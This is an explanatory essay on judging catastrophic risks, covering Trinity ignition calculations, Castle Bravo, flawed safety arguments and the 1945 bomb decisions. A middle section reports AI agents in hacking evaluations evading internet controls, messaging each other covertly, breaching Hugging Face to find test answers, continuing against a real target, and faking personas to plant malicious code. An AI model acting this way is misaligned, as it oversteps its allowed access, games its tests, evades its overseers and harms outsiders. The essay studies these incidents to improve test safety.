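Developers usually test a technology to find its dangers before anyone relies on it. This works when a failed test does limited damage, because people can then study the failure and try again. But if the first atomic explosion had set the atmosphere on fire, nobody would have survived to correct the mistake, so the physicists had to rule out that danger by calculation before the test.

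### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley, California, to discuss atomic weapons. Edward Teller hoped to use the heat of an atomic bomb to start fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. He asked whether the same heat could make the nitrogen in the air fuse.

*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* contains a transcript of Horgan's 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who was at the meeting and later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Bethe recalled that Oppenheimer found the idea alarming and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". He thought this soon convinced Teller, and also Oppenheimer when he returned. At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem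 to Emil Konopinski, who worked it out in much more detail.

A fire can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse only if they collide at enormous speed, which requires an enormous temperature. The collisions also heat the electrons in the air. Fast electrons give off radiation when they pass close to nuclei, and because air is transparent to this radiation, it escapes and carries the energy away. The physicists therefore compared two rates:

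safety factor = energy lost to radiation per second / energy released by fusion per second

If this ratio is above 1 at every temperature, any reaction dies out.

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 report, LA-602. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that each nucleus presented a target of 2 barns (the unit physicists use for the size of a nuclear target). In measured reactions between nitrogen and neutrons, the figure peaked at about an eighth of a barn. Even with this assumption, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature.

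The margin was smallest at very high temperatures, falling below 3 near 10 million electronvolts, or more than 100 billion degrees. Only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. Radiation escaping from such a large volume would also take extra energy from the electrons, through an effect that Compton himself had discovered, and this would stop the reaction.

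In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) gave a simpler argument about the bombs that existed then. Much of a bomb's weight is inert material, so the surrounding air reaches only about 1 million degrees, compared with about 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even at the star's temperature, protons would take several million years to use up the sun's carbon, at least 10¹⁴ times slower than an explosion. A star can sustain such slow reactions because its radiation takes so long to escape, whereas the small volume heated by a bomb loses its energy almost at once.

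### What the physicists had settled before Trinity

Bethe later told Horgan that it was "absolutely clear" before the Trinity test of July 1945 that the bomb would not set the air on fire. Fermi offered bets on whether it would, but according to Bethe he was joking to relieve the tension. On the morning of the test, Bethe worried instead that a component he had helped design would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

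LA-602, which is dated after the test, is more guarded. It concludes that it would be unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but adds that further work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations. It also warns that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination.

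Bethe's certainty and this reservation are compatible because they concern different cases. Bethe was talking about a bomb that would heat the air to about 1 million degrees. LA-602 considered air at any temperature and weapons nobody had yet built, and Bethe agreed that any improved bomb would need its own detailed study before a test. But his account of what was clear in 1945 comes from an interview 46 years later. Soon after the war he sounded less certain, telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time.

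### The "three in a million" attributed to Compton

Many accounts of Trinity say that the physicists put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Buck as writing that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had proved greater than about three in a million, and that calculation "proved the figures slightly less".

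Compton's limit for stopping was therefore three in a million, if Buck understood him correctly, and the calculated risk was supposedly just below it. Later writers blurred the distinction between the limit and the calculated risk. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited a probability of slightly less than three in a million as if it were a scientific result. An addendum to Horgan's interview gives the figure as one in three million, about a ninth of the number Buck printed.

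There are good reasons to doubt that anyone calculated such a probability. LA-602 compares rates of energy gain and loss but does not convert the comparison into odds. In reply to Dudley, Bethe wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. He told Horgan that Compton had never seen his or Konopinski's calculations.

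Compton wrote in his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), that the bombs must never be made without a "firm and reliable conclusion" that they could not explode the air or the sea (quoted in CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test*, 2025). The passage supports a limit of some kind on acceptable risk but gives no number. He may have given Buck a figure three years later to illustrate how small a risk he would have accepted, but no known calculation from the project produced it.

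### Castle Bravo and the missing reaction

Konopinski and his colleagues could allow for a quantity they had not measured by assuming a dangerous value for it. That method does not help with a reaction nobody has thought to include.

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* reports that the bomb's designers expected a yield of five to six megatons (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT). The bomb produced 15. The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives the designers' estimate as four to eight megatons, and even the top of that range is only about half the actual yield.

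Lithium-6 made up only 40 per cent of the lithium in Bravo's fuel. The designers had counted on it for the explosion and expected little from the rest, mostly lithium-7. But The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build* explains that neutrons turned the lithium-7 into helium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses very energetically. Physicists had long known that tritium was a powerful fuel. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) records that Konopinski proposed it at the same Berkeley meeting in 1942. Bravo's designers had overlooked this way of making it, and radioactive fallout came down on inhabited islands.

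The estimated range did not show that the model was incomplete, because every figure in the range came from that model. The designers could have narrowed the range by measuring the known reactions more precisely and still been wrong.

Bravo's yield was about 2.5 times the best estimate. An error of that size would not have made Trinity dangerous, because Bethe's comparison with the stars left a margin of at least 10¹⁴. But it could have used up the margin at the highest temperatures in LA-602, where the assumptions were deliberately pessimistic.

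### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, as it did at Bravo, or someone may make an arithmetical mistake. The full risk has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

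The vertical bar means "if the argument is". Suppose a safety report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument in one such report in a thousand is flawed, and that when it is, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The first part of the sum is then about one in a billion, and the second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the risk in the report.

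| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| Zero | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |

In the second row, a proof that disaster is impossible hardly changes the total, because the proof may be wrong. Bethe's "simply impossible" sets only the first part of the sum to zero. If a flawed proof left a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster, the chance that the proof was flawed would have to be below three in 1,000 to meet the limit that Buck attributed to Compton.

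Ord and his colleagues tested their approach on risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper on the same problem, reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. It objects that the chance of an error in such an estimate is far greater than the estimate itself. With the flaw rates above, a claim of 10⁻⁴⁰ gives the same total risk as a claim of one in a trillion.

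Adding a second argument helps much more than calculating the first to extra decimal places. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, as in the third row. The benefit is smaller if the same mistake could undermine both arguments. Bethe's comparison with the stars partly served as such a check, since stars contain the same elements as air and water and do not burn them explosively. He called it only supplementary evidence because physicists also relied on theory to estimate the temperatures inside stars.

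### Would this forbid almost any experiment?

No one can prove that a safety argument has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If every flawed argument left a one-in-a-thousand risk of killing everyone, every new experiment would carry a one-in-a-million risk of doing so. With 8 billion people alive, that averages 8,000 deaths per experiment. A regulator who took this figure literally would close every laboratory.

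But the risk left by a flawed argument differs greatly between experiments. If a chemist's safety assessment for a new house paint contains a mistake, the paint might poison someone, but it would still almost certainly not end the world. People have made many similar paints, and there is no known way for one to cause a global disaster. In the fourth row of the table, lowering the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed to one in a million removes nearly all the extra risk. The formula matters most for experiments that create conditions without a close precedent and for which someone has identified a route to catastrophe.

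Bethe gave a similar answer in 1946 to people who thought his calculation stretched existing knowledge too far. The particles heated by a bomb have less energy than those physicists routinely studied in laboratories. He thought extending a theory to lower energies was much safer than extending it to higher ones, where new phenomena were certain to appear. He had also assumed the strongest possible version of the effect most likely to upset his estimate, and the result was still many powers of ten short of a chain reaction.

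The formula also doesn't determine what risk is worth taking. A one-in-a-million chance of disaster might be acceptable in a test that removes a larger danger, but unacceptable in one that only satisfies curiosity. Nobody has a large sample of safety arguments about global catastrophes in which to count the flawed ones, so "one in a thousand" is a guess, and so is the risk that remains if an argument fails. The formula is therefore more useful for showing where more checking would help than for producing a figure to compare with a legal limit.

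### When AI agents under test reached real systems

In 2026 three organisations reported that AI agents had acted against outsiders' systems during tests of the agents' hacking ability. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools. None of the incidents came close to a global catastrophe, but in each, people outside the test bore some of the risk.

The most serious incident began inside the AI company OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and communicated with one another without permission. In July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to their test. None of OpenAI's models had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks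 the agents discussed with one another.

The agents obtained a limited amount of private data and took control of some of Hugging Face's servers. Many carried on for days after finding an answer that would have passed, because they wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had found it. The intrusion did not improve their scores.

OpenAI had a chance to stop the tests earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed the tests, and within days the agents found new ways around the controls. OpenAI detected the activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)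 reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research also analysed the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in six runs, the earliest in April. The test instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor had left the connection open.

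The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, and published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. An unreleased research model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. An operational failure is a better explanation of how the models reached the internet than of why Opus 4.7 continued.

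The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one evaluation. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people online to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

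AISI stresses that its test conditions partly enabled this behaviour and that it cannot say how often it would happen elsewhere. Some agents had faulty instructions that made the task appear impossible by legitimate means, but others with correct instructions did the same. The agents acted between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July. AISI acknowledges that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not review that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

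Each organisation's safety argument had a false premise. OpenAI expected its barriers to hold, Anthropic believed there was no connection, and AISI did not expect its agents to use an open connection against real people. In the formula of Ord and his colleagues, better barriers reduce the chance that the argument is flawed, but the harm if it is flawed depends on what the model can do. The same weakness in a test therefore becomes more dangerous as models become more capable.

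These tests were supposed to let developers learn about a model without using it in the world. Once the agents reached outside systems, the model was being used in the world, and the people affected had not agreed to take part. Both companies halted some of their work afterwards. Engineers can replace stolen passwords and rebuild servers, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of stolen data.

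In one respect the tests were riskier than a public release. The testers had removed or reduced the usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened. A developer therefore needs a reason to believe a test is safe before it knows from the results how dangerous the model is. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and plans to monitor agents while they work so it can block actions outside the test.

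## How the choice of 1945 was narrowed before it was made

Once physicists had ruled out the bomb igniting the atmosphere, the remaining choices about it concerned the war. Between April and July 1945, officers, scientists and officials settled where, when and how the United States would use it. President Truman did not attend most of the meetings where they did this, and he never signed an order to use the bomb. Malloy (2009), in *Four Days in May*, found no evidence that any senior American official ever considered whether to use it.

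### Plans that Truman inherited

Work at Los Alamos had narrowed the choice of targets before Truman became president on 12 April 1945. From 1944 its engineers designed a bomb that would destroy lightly built structures by blast, and Japanese cities were full of them. By December 1944, according to Malloy, the only question left for William Parsons, who ran the laboratory's Ordnance Division, was which Japanese city to destroy first.

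Stimson and Groves gave Truman his first full briefing on 25 April. Groves's written report included plans for using the bomb and stated that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan" (quoted in Burr, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, 2005). The meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes, and Groves later recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he didn't like to read papers. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), doubts that anyone could have absorbed the 23-page report in that time.

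### The Target Committee

The scientists and air force officers on Groves's Target Committee met for the first time on 27 April. They decided to look for urban areas at least three miles across. They ranked Tokyo low because earlier raids had burned most of it, leaving too little for the new bomb to destroy.

The Target Committee held its second meeting on 10 and 11 May in Oppenheimer's office at Los Alamos. *Summary of Target Committee Meetings* (Derry and Ramsey, 1945) lists three criteria for a target. It had to be important and lie in an urban area more than three miles across, it had to be vulnerable to blast, and it had to be unlikely to be attacked by other American bombers before August. The air force was willing to reserve five such places, and the committee ranked Kyoto first and Hiroshima second. It wanted the greatest psychological effect on Japan and a first use spectacular enough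 for other countries to recognise the weapon's importance. It favoured Kyoto partly because it thought people living in an intellectual centre would better appreciate the weapon's significance.

The committee rejected isolated military targets and agreed that any small military objective should lie inside a much larger area that the blast could damage, in case the crew missed. Its members did not know how powerful the bombs would be. They planned for an explosion equal to 5,000 or 15,000 tons of high explosive from the uranium bomb, and 700 to 5,000 tons from the plutonium bomb. After the Trinity test of a plutonium device in July, Groves estimated 15,000 to 20,000 tons, at least three times the committee's highest figure for that type. The planners now knew much more about the bomb's power, but they still planned to attack a city.

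At its last meeting, on 28 May, the committee selected Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata. It agreed to aim for the centre of whichever city the crew attacked and to disregard the location of industrial areas, which were small, scattered and on the outskirts. This ruled out aiming at a particular factory, although more senior officials continued to discuss doing so.

### Surrender terms and the fate of Kyoto

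Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state and a former ambassador to Japan, saw Truman the same day. He argued that the main obstacle to surrender was the Japanese belief that it would mean the end of the emperor's throne, and asked for a public statement to the contrary. Truman told him to consult Stimson, Marshall and the secretary of the navy, James Forrestal.

When officials met on 29 May, Stimson agreed with softening the surrender terms but said the time was wrong. Marshall supported him, and the group took no action. Stimson wrote in his diary that he could not discuss the bomb in front of some of the people there, even though it "would govern the whole situation". He expected to return to the terms when the bomb was nearly ready. Malloy argues that this delay separated diplomacy from military planning at the worst moment, because officials then decided how to use the bomb without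 first agreeing what kind of surrender they would accept.

When the others had gone, Marshall described an alternative to a surprise attack on a city. The United States might first use the bomb on a purely military target, such as a large naval installation. If that did not produce a complete result, it could name several manufacturing areas, tell Japan that it intended to destroy those areas, and warn the people there to leave. Neither Marshall nor Stimson had yet seen the Target Committee's recommendations.

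Stimson demanded to see the list of three targets. Groves replied that he would rather show it to Marshall first, and Stimson told him that he would have the final say on this matter. Stimson and Marshall refused to approve the three targets. Stimson eventually kept Kyoto off the list, but his wider objection to the deliberate killing of civilians did not change the plan to attack a city.

### The Interim Committee's recommendation

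Groves later said that Stimson had set up the Interim Committee less for its advice than to show Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not made the decision alone. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History also quotes Arthur Compton as recalling that the bomb's use seemed "a foregone conclusion" from the beginning.

On 31 May the committee met from 10 a.m. to 1.15 p.m. and again from 2.15 to 4.15. It spent most of the morning on the postwar world, including whether to discuss atomic energy with the Soviet Union. Members discussed a demonstration of the bomb informally over lunch, for an hour at most, and the subject carried over into a general discussion of targets. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*, Lawrence suggested the idea. The group rejected it because the bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the aircraft or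 move American prisoners into the area, and a later attack would have less shock value. Marshall, who had proposed a naval base as a target two days earlier, left at lunchtime and missed the discussion of targets.

Stimson summed up the afternoon's discussion by saying that the United States would give no warning and could not concentrate on a civilian area, but should make a profound psychological impression on as many inhabitants as possible. Conant suggested as the target a vital war plant with many workers, closely surrounded by their houses, and the others agreed. These conclusions ruled out a demonstration, an isolated base and an attack after a warning. No expert on Japan took part, and Malloy found no evidence that members discussed how killing civilians would lead the Japanese government to surrender.

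On 1 June the committee, whose members were civilians, formally recommended the attack, adding that the final selection of the target was essentially a military decision. Byrnes wrote in his memoir *All in One Lifetime* (1958) that he went from the committee to Truman, who reluctantly agreed that he could think of no alternative.

When Stimson reported to Truman on 6 June, he also said he wanted to limit conventional bombing of Japanese cities, for two reasons. He did not want the United States to get a reputation for "outdoing Hitler in atrocities", and he feared that the air force would leave no suitable city in which to demonstrate the new weapon's strength. Truman laughed and said he understood.

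On 21 June, after the Scientific Panel had advised against a demonstration, the committee again recommended an early attack without warning. It now described the target as a military installation or war plant surrounded by or next to homes and other vulnerable buildings. It also recommended ending the commitment in the wartime Quebec agreement that neither Britain nor the United States would use the bomb against third parties without the other's consent (the clause is quoted in a State Department collection of documents).

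Six days later Ralph Bard, the committee's navy member, broke with his colleagues and asked for a preliminary warning to Japan. His memorandum reached Stimson but did not change the plan. Alperovitz cites evidence that Bard also took his case to Truman, but Burr notes that Bard later denied this and that White House appointment logs support his denial.

### The White House meeting of 18 June

Truman did make a formal choice about invading Japan. Teaching American History's *Minutes of Meetings held at the White House* (1945) records him questioning his advisers one by one about a landing planned for 1 November on Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, intended to use 766,700 assault troops against an estimated 350,000 defenders. Truman approved the landing and put off a decision on the later attack near Tokyo.

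Admiral Ernest King, the head of the navy, supported this approach. He pointed out that the United States could stop preparing for the Tokyo attack at any time, but could not make the preparations later if it did not begin now. Preparing early kept the option open, and Truman would have another chance to decide before any attack. The meeting did close off other possibilities for the time being. Marshall argued that air power alone would not defeat Japan, and Truman said he could not yet act to change public opinion on unconditional surrender.

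The minutes contain no comparable discussion of the bomb, only a reference to "certain other matters" that may have included it. John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, later recalled proposing that the United States offer to keep the emperor and reveal the bomb's existence if Japan still refused to surrender. He said that Byrnes blocked the idea. In another account, by the historian Forrest Pogue, McCloy raised the subject by asking why the United States should not use the bomb. Burr reports that no document from the time records what the group said about the bomb.

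### The order of 25 July

Stimson showed Truman the bomb's schedule at Potsdam on 24 July. Truman was delighted and said it gave him his cue for the public warning to Japan. Air force commanders wanted written authority for the attack, so Groves drafted an order in Washington, and Marshall and Stimson approved it from Potsdam. General Thomas Handy, standing in for Marshall, sent it to General Carl Spaatz, the air commander in the Pacific, on 25 July.

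The order authorised Spaatz to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon as the weather allowed visual bombing after about 3 August. He was to use additional bombs on these targets "as soon as made ready by the project staff". Malloy thinks Stimson almost certainly discussed the order with Truman before approving it.

Handy issued the order a day before the Potsdam Declaration called on Japan to surrender. Truman could still have cancelled the attack if Japan had accepted, but nobody had to ask him again if it refused. The order also required no second decision after the first bomb, and it did not provide for a pause in which Truman could learn how Japan's leaders had reacted. Poor weather delayed the attack on Hiroshima until 6 August. Three days later another crew, unable to bomb Kokura, attacked Nagasaki instead.

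### Truman takes back control

On 10 August Groves told Marshall in a memorandum that the next plutonium core would leave for the Pacific within days and the bomb would be ready to use within a week. Marshall wrote at the bottom that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". It is unclear when he wrote this, but Truman told his cabinet that afternoon that he had stopped the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, recorded him saying that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible and that he disliked killing "all those kids".

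The July order had allowed attacks to continue unless someone intervened. After 10 August, commanders needed Truman's approval to use another bomb. He had not ruled out a third attack. National Security Archive's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017) describes a British report that he was weighing one on 14 August, hours before he received Japan's surrender. The change shows that the president could require his approval for each use with a short instruction, and Truman could have given that instruction in July.

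### Stimson's account of bomb or invasion

Critics of the bombings troubled Stimson, and in February 1947 he published a defence, "The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb", in *Harper's* magazine. According to Malloy, Stimson and other defenders of the attacks described a stark choice between a costly invasion and using the bomb on Japanese cities.

The minutes of 18 June do not show such a choice. The Joint Chiefs thought Japan might surrender before it was completely defeated, under the combined effect of bombing, blockade and a landing, perhaps with Soviet entry into the war. *The Manhattan Project* describes Stimson as hoping to avoid an invasion by redefining the surrender terms or using the bomb. So in 1945 he had at least one more alternative in mind than his later account suggests.

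The number of casualties expected from an invasion is also disputed. Postwar defenders of the bomb wrote of hundreds of thousands, or even a million. On 18 June the Joint Chiefs declined to give a total, but expected casualties in the first 30 days on Kyushu to be no higher than in the battle for Luzon in the Philippines, where 31,000 Americans had been killed, wounded or gone missing. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's personal chief of staff, thought the 35 per cent casualty rate on Okinawa was a better guide. That rate would mean about 268,000 casualties in the whole Kyushu force. Admiral Ernest King expected a figure between those for Luzon and Okinawa. Truman had reason to fear very heavy casualties, even though nobody asked him to choose between a landing and the bomb.

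### Whether anyone decided

The historian Barton Bernstein argues that Truman inherited the assumption that the United States would use the bomb and never questioned it. In this view, officials considered the bomb a legitimate weapon and felt no need to look for ways to avoid using it. Groves's biographer Robert Norris describes Truman's decision as one "not to override previous plans". Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue instead that Truman made a real choice among several forms of diplomacy and warfare.

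The April briefing and the July order support Bernstein and Norris, since Groves had plans for Japan before Truman knew the details of the project, and the order went out without a presidential signature. But Marshall proposed a naval target, the Interim Committee discussed a demonstration, and Bard asked for a warning. The assumption that the bomb would be used was therefore stronger than the assumption that it would be used on a city without warning. A full debate might still have led to the same attacks, because those who raised alternatives did not show that any of them would make Japan surrender.

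Malloy conjectures that Stimson came to accept the bombing of a city by deceiving himself into regarding a war plant surrounded by homes as a mainly military target. Groves made this easier, since he apparently never told Stimson that the Target Committee had decided to ignore the position of factories. The record of Marshall's proposal and Groves's note on the rejected targets show that Stimson and Marshall had doubts, but the minutes of 31 May do not record why Stimson gave way.

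### What Truman understood

On the day the order went out, Truman wrote in his journal that he had told Stimson to aim at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors", not women and children. The people involved had described the target very differently.

| Date | Who | Intended target |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Target Committee | The centre of a city, wherever its factories were |
| 29 May | Marshall | A military objective first, such as a large naval installation |
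| 1 June | Interim Committee | A war plant surrounded by workers' homes |
| 25 July | Truman, in his journal | A "purely military" target |
| 25 July | Handy's order | One of four named cities |

Wellerstein argues that Truman meant what he wrote but misunderstood the plan. Stimson had been urging him to spare Kyoto, and Truman may have taken this as a choice between a civilian target and a military one. Wellerstein also thinks it is unclear whether Truman expected two bombs in quick succession. The schedule he saw on 24 July listed a bomb "of tested type" for about 6 August and another for about 24 August. It left out the untested uranium bomb, which would be ready at nearly the same time as the first bomb listed.

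Some evidence counts against this reading. Groves had told Truman in his April report that both types would be available in August. On 6 June Truman heard Stimson worry that no undamaged city would be left for the bomb, which would be a strange concern if the weapon were meant for soldiers and sailors. Bernstein and Richard Frank, another historian of the war's end, allow that Truman may have deceived himself about the targets. We cannot tell from the journal alone whether he was mistaken or avoiding the truth.

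Truman's behaviour in August is more informative. On 8 August, Stimson briefed him on the scale of the destruction in Hiroshima, and Truman spoke of his terrible responsibility. He did not stop the attack on Nagasaki the next day, but he did stop a third attack. He may not have realised how soon the second bomb would follow, or he may have accepted two attacks and lost his willingness to kill civilians as more reports arrived.

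### The Soviet motive

Alperovitz argues that concern about the Soviet Union influenced Truman and his advisers most, and that they knew of other ways to end the war. In his diary in mid-May, Stimson called the bomb a "master card" in American diplomacy. On 21 May Truman told the former ambassador Joseph Davies that he wanted to postpone his meeting with Stalin until July, when the bomb would have been tested. On 6 June Truman and Stimson agreed that any atomic partnership with Moscow would depend on Soviet concessions over Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria.

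These records show that both men expected the bomb to strengthen their position against the Soviet Union, but not that this expectation caused the attacks. Groves had named Japan as the target before any of these conversations. On 18 June Truman still wanted all the Soviet help against Japan he could get. He did not have Stimson ask Marshall whether Soviet entry was still necessary until after the Trinity test had succeeded, and by then the Interim Committee had twice recommended an attack. Historians with views as different as Robert Maddox's and Gabriel Kolko's also deny that Truman timed the Potsdam conference to intimidate the Soviets with the bomb.

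The hope of a diplomatic advantage over the Soviet Union could still have mattered by discouraging second thoughts. An official who expects such an advantage from a weapon has less reason to look hard for ways to avoid using it. This claim is weaker than Alperovitz's and fits the documents better.

### How the alternatives lost ground

After April, opponents of using the bomb would have had to interrupt work already in progress, while supporters could let it continue. In an interview in the early 1960s, Groves said recent writers were wrong to imagine a formal paper in which the president named a place and a date. The July order extended this arrangement to later bombs by leaving their timing to the people who assembled and delivered them.

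The influence of the money already spent is harder to establish. The project had cost two billion dollars, and Malloy lists the investment among the likely reasons for Stimson's assent. But his evidence is circumstantial, and in April Truman showed no concern about the cost. Economists hold that unrecoverable spending should not affect later decisions. The design that the money had paid for was still relevant, because it made the bomb much better suited to a city than to a small fortified target.

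Secrecy kept apart people who needed to talk to one another. On 29 May, Stimson had experts on Japan in his office but would not discuss the bomb in front of the whole group. Two days later he could discuss it freely with the Interim Committee, which had no expert on Japan. The Target Committee kept only three copies of its May minutes, in the offices of Groves, Oppenheimer and Parsons. Secrecy had a military purpose, but it also made outsiders unlikely to notice that the target Stimson described differed from the one the air crews had.

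The way officials framed the question also narrowed the choice. Almost every option the Interim Committee discussed was a way of using the bomb against Japan. The committee was not considering the broader question of how to end the war, so it had no reason to compare these options with holding the bomb back while Grew's surrender terms or a Soviet declaration of war took effect.

Stimson tried to reopen both matters at Potsdam. He asked Truman to assure Japan that it could keep its emperor, and spoke to General Henry Arnold, head of the air force, about the killing of women and children. But the Soviet Union was about to enter the war, the Allies were arguing over the postwar settlement, and commanders were waiting for orders. Truman and Byrnes left the assurance out of the declaration, and all four targets in the order were cities.

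## The 1945 dispute over demonstrating the bomb or using it

James Franck and six colleagues in Chicago thought officials were treating the bomb too narrowly, as a means of defeating Japan. In *The Franck Report*, they asked the government to decide on the bomb's first use as a matter of long-range national policy, with international control of nuclear weapons as the main aim. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb to other countries before attacking anyone with it.

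### An argument about trust

Their reasoning had five steps:

1. The United States could not keep the bomb to itself. Soviet physicists had understood the basic science by 1940, and a country with a fifth of the world's land almost certainly had uranium.
2. A larger stockpile would not make Americans safe. A rival that feared being outgunned might strike first, and much of the country's industry and population was crowded into a few cities.
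3. Protection would have to come from international control, since the only alternative was to disperse those cities.
4. Other countries had as much to fear from nuclear war, so only a lack of mutual trust stood in the way of an agreement.
5. A surprise attack could destroy that trust. Other governments would find it hard to believe that a nation which had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly released it wanted to abolish it.

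The Franck Report proposed exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations, the countries allied against the Axis. The United States could then tell the world that it had the weapon but had not used it in war, and offer to renounce it under joint supervision. Military censors later inked out a sentence expressing the scientists' fear that a surprise attack would make their country look like a "nascent Germany".

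The scientists also gave reasons for giving up a military advantage. They doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to resist, since ordinary air raids would already have destroyed its largest cities. They added that the United States had large stocks of poison gas, yet polls showed the public opposed using it even to win the war sooner.

The fourth step is the weakest, because a government might want its own bomb whether or not it trusted the United States. In *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power*, von Hippel and Yoshida (2016) think Stalin's paranoia might have led to an arms race even after a demonstration and an offer of international control.

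Newman (2003), in *Moral Judgments and Wars of the Twentieth Century*, defends the bombings and calls the Franck Report incoherent for describing the bomb as both uniquely dangerous and too weak to make Japan surrender. Both claims could be true, since a weapon might add little to the destruction Japan had already suffered and still horrify neutral countries. But the report did underestimate the bomb. It described an explosion equal to 20,000 tons of TNT as ten years away, and the Trinity explosion came close to that five weeks later.

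### If international control was hopeless

Franck and his colleagues made a separate argument for readers who expected no agreement. They said the United States should delay revealing the bomb for as long as possible, because revealing it would immediately start an arms race.

The United States was only nearing the end of the first stage of production, which depended on a rare form of uranium. The next stage would turn the common forms of uranium and thorium into bomb material, and the country could have a substantial stockpile in five or six years. Until the United States revealed the bomb, other countries would have to join the race reluctantly, without knowing that a bomb would work. After that, the scientists thought, rivals might need three or four years to overcome the existing American lead and eight to ten to draw level.

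The scientists acknowledged that this is an argument against an early demonstration as well as an early attack. They also saw that waiting might fail, because the public might refuse to pay for further work on a weapon it had never seen, or enough information might leak to start the race anyway. Newman replies that Stalin was already in the race, in which case silence would have gained less time than the scientists hoped.

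Franck and his colleagues thus opposed a surprise attack whether or not international control was possible. But a government that took their advice would still have had to judge the chances of control before deciding whether to demonstrate the bomb or keep it secret, because a demonstration would permanently end the secrecy.

The Franck Report said that using the bomb against Japan might be acceptable after a demonstration if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps following an ultimatum to surrender or evacuate a region. Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that officials and later historians have often overlooked these conditions.

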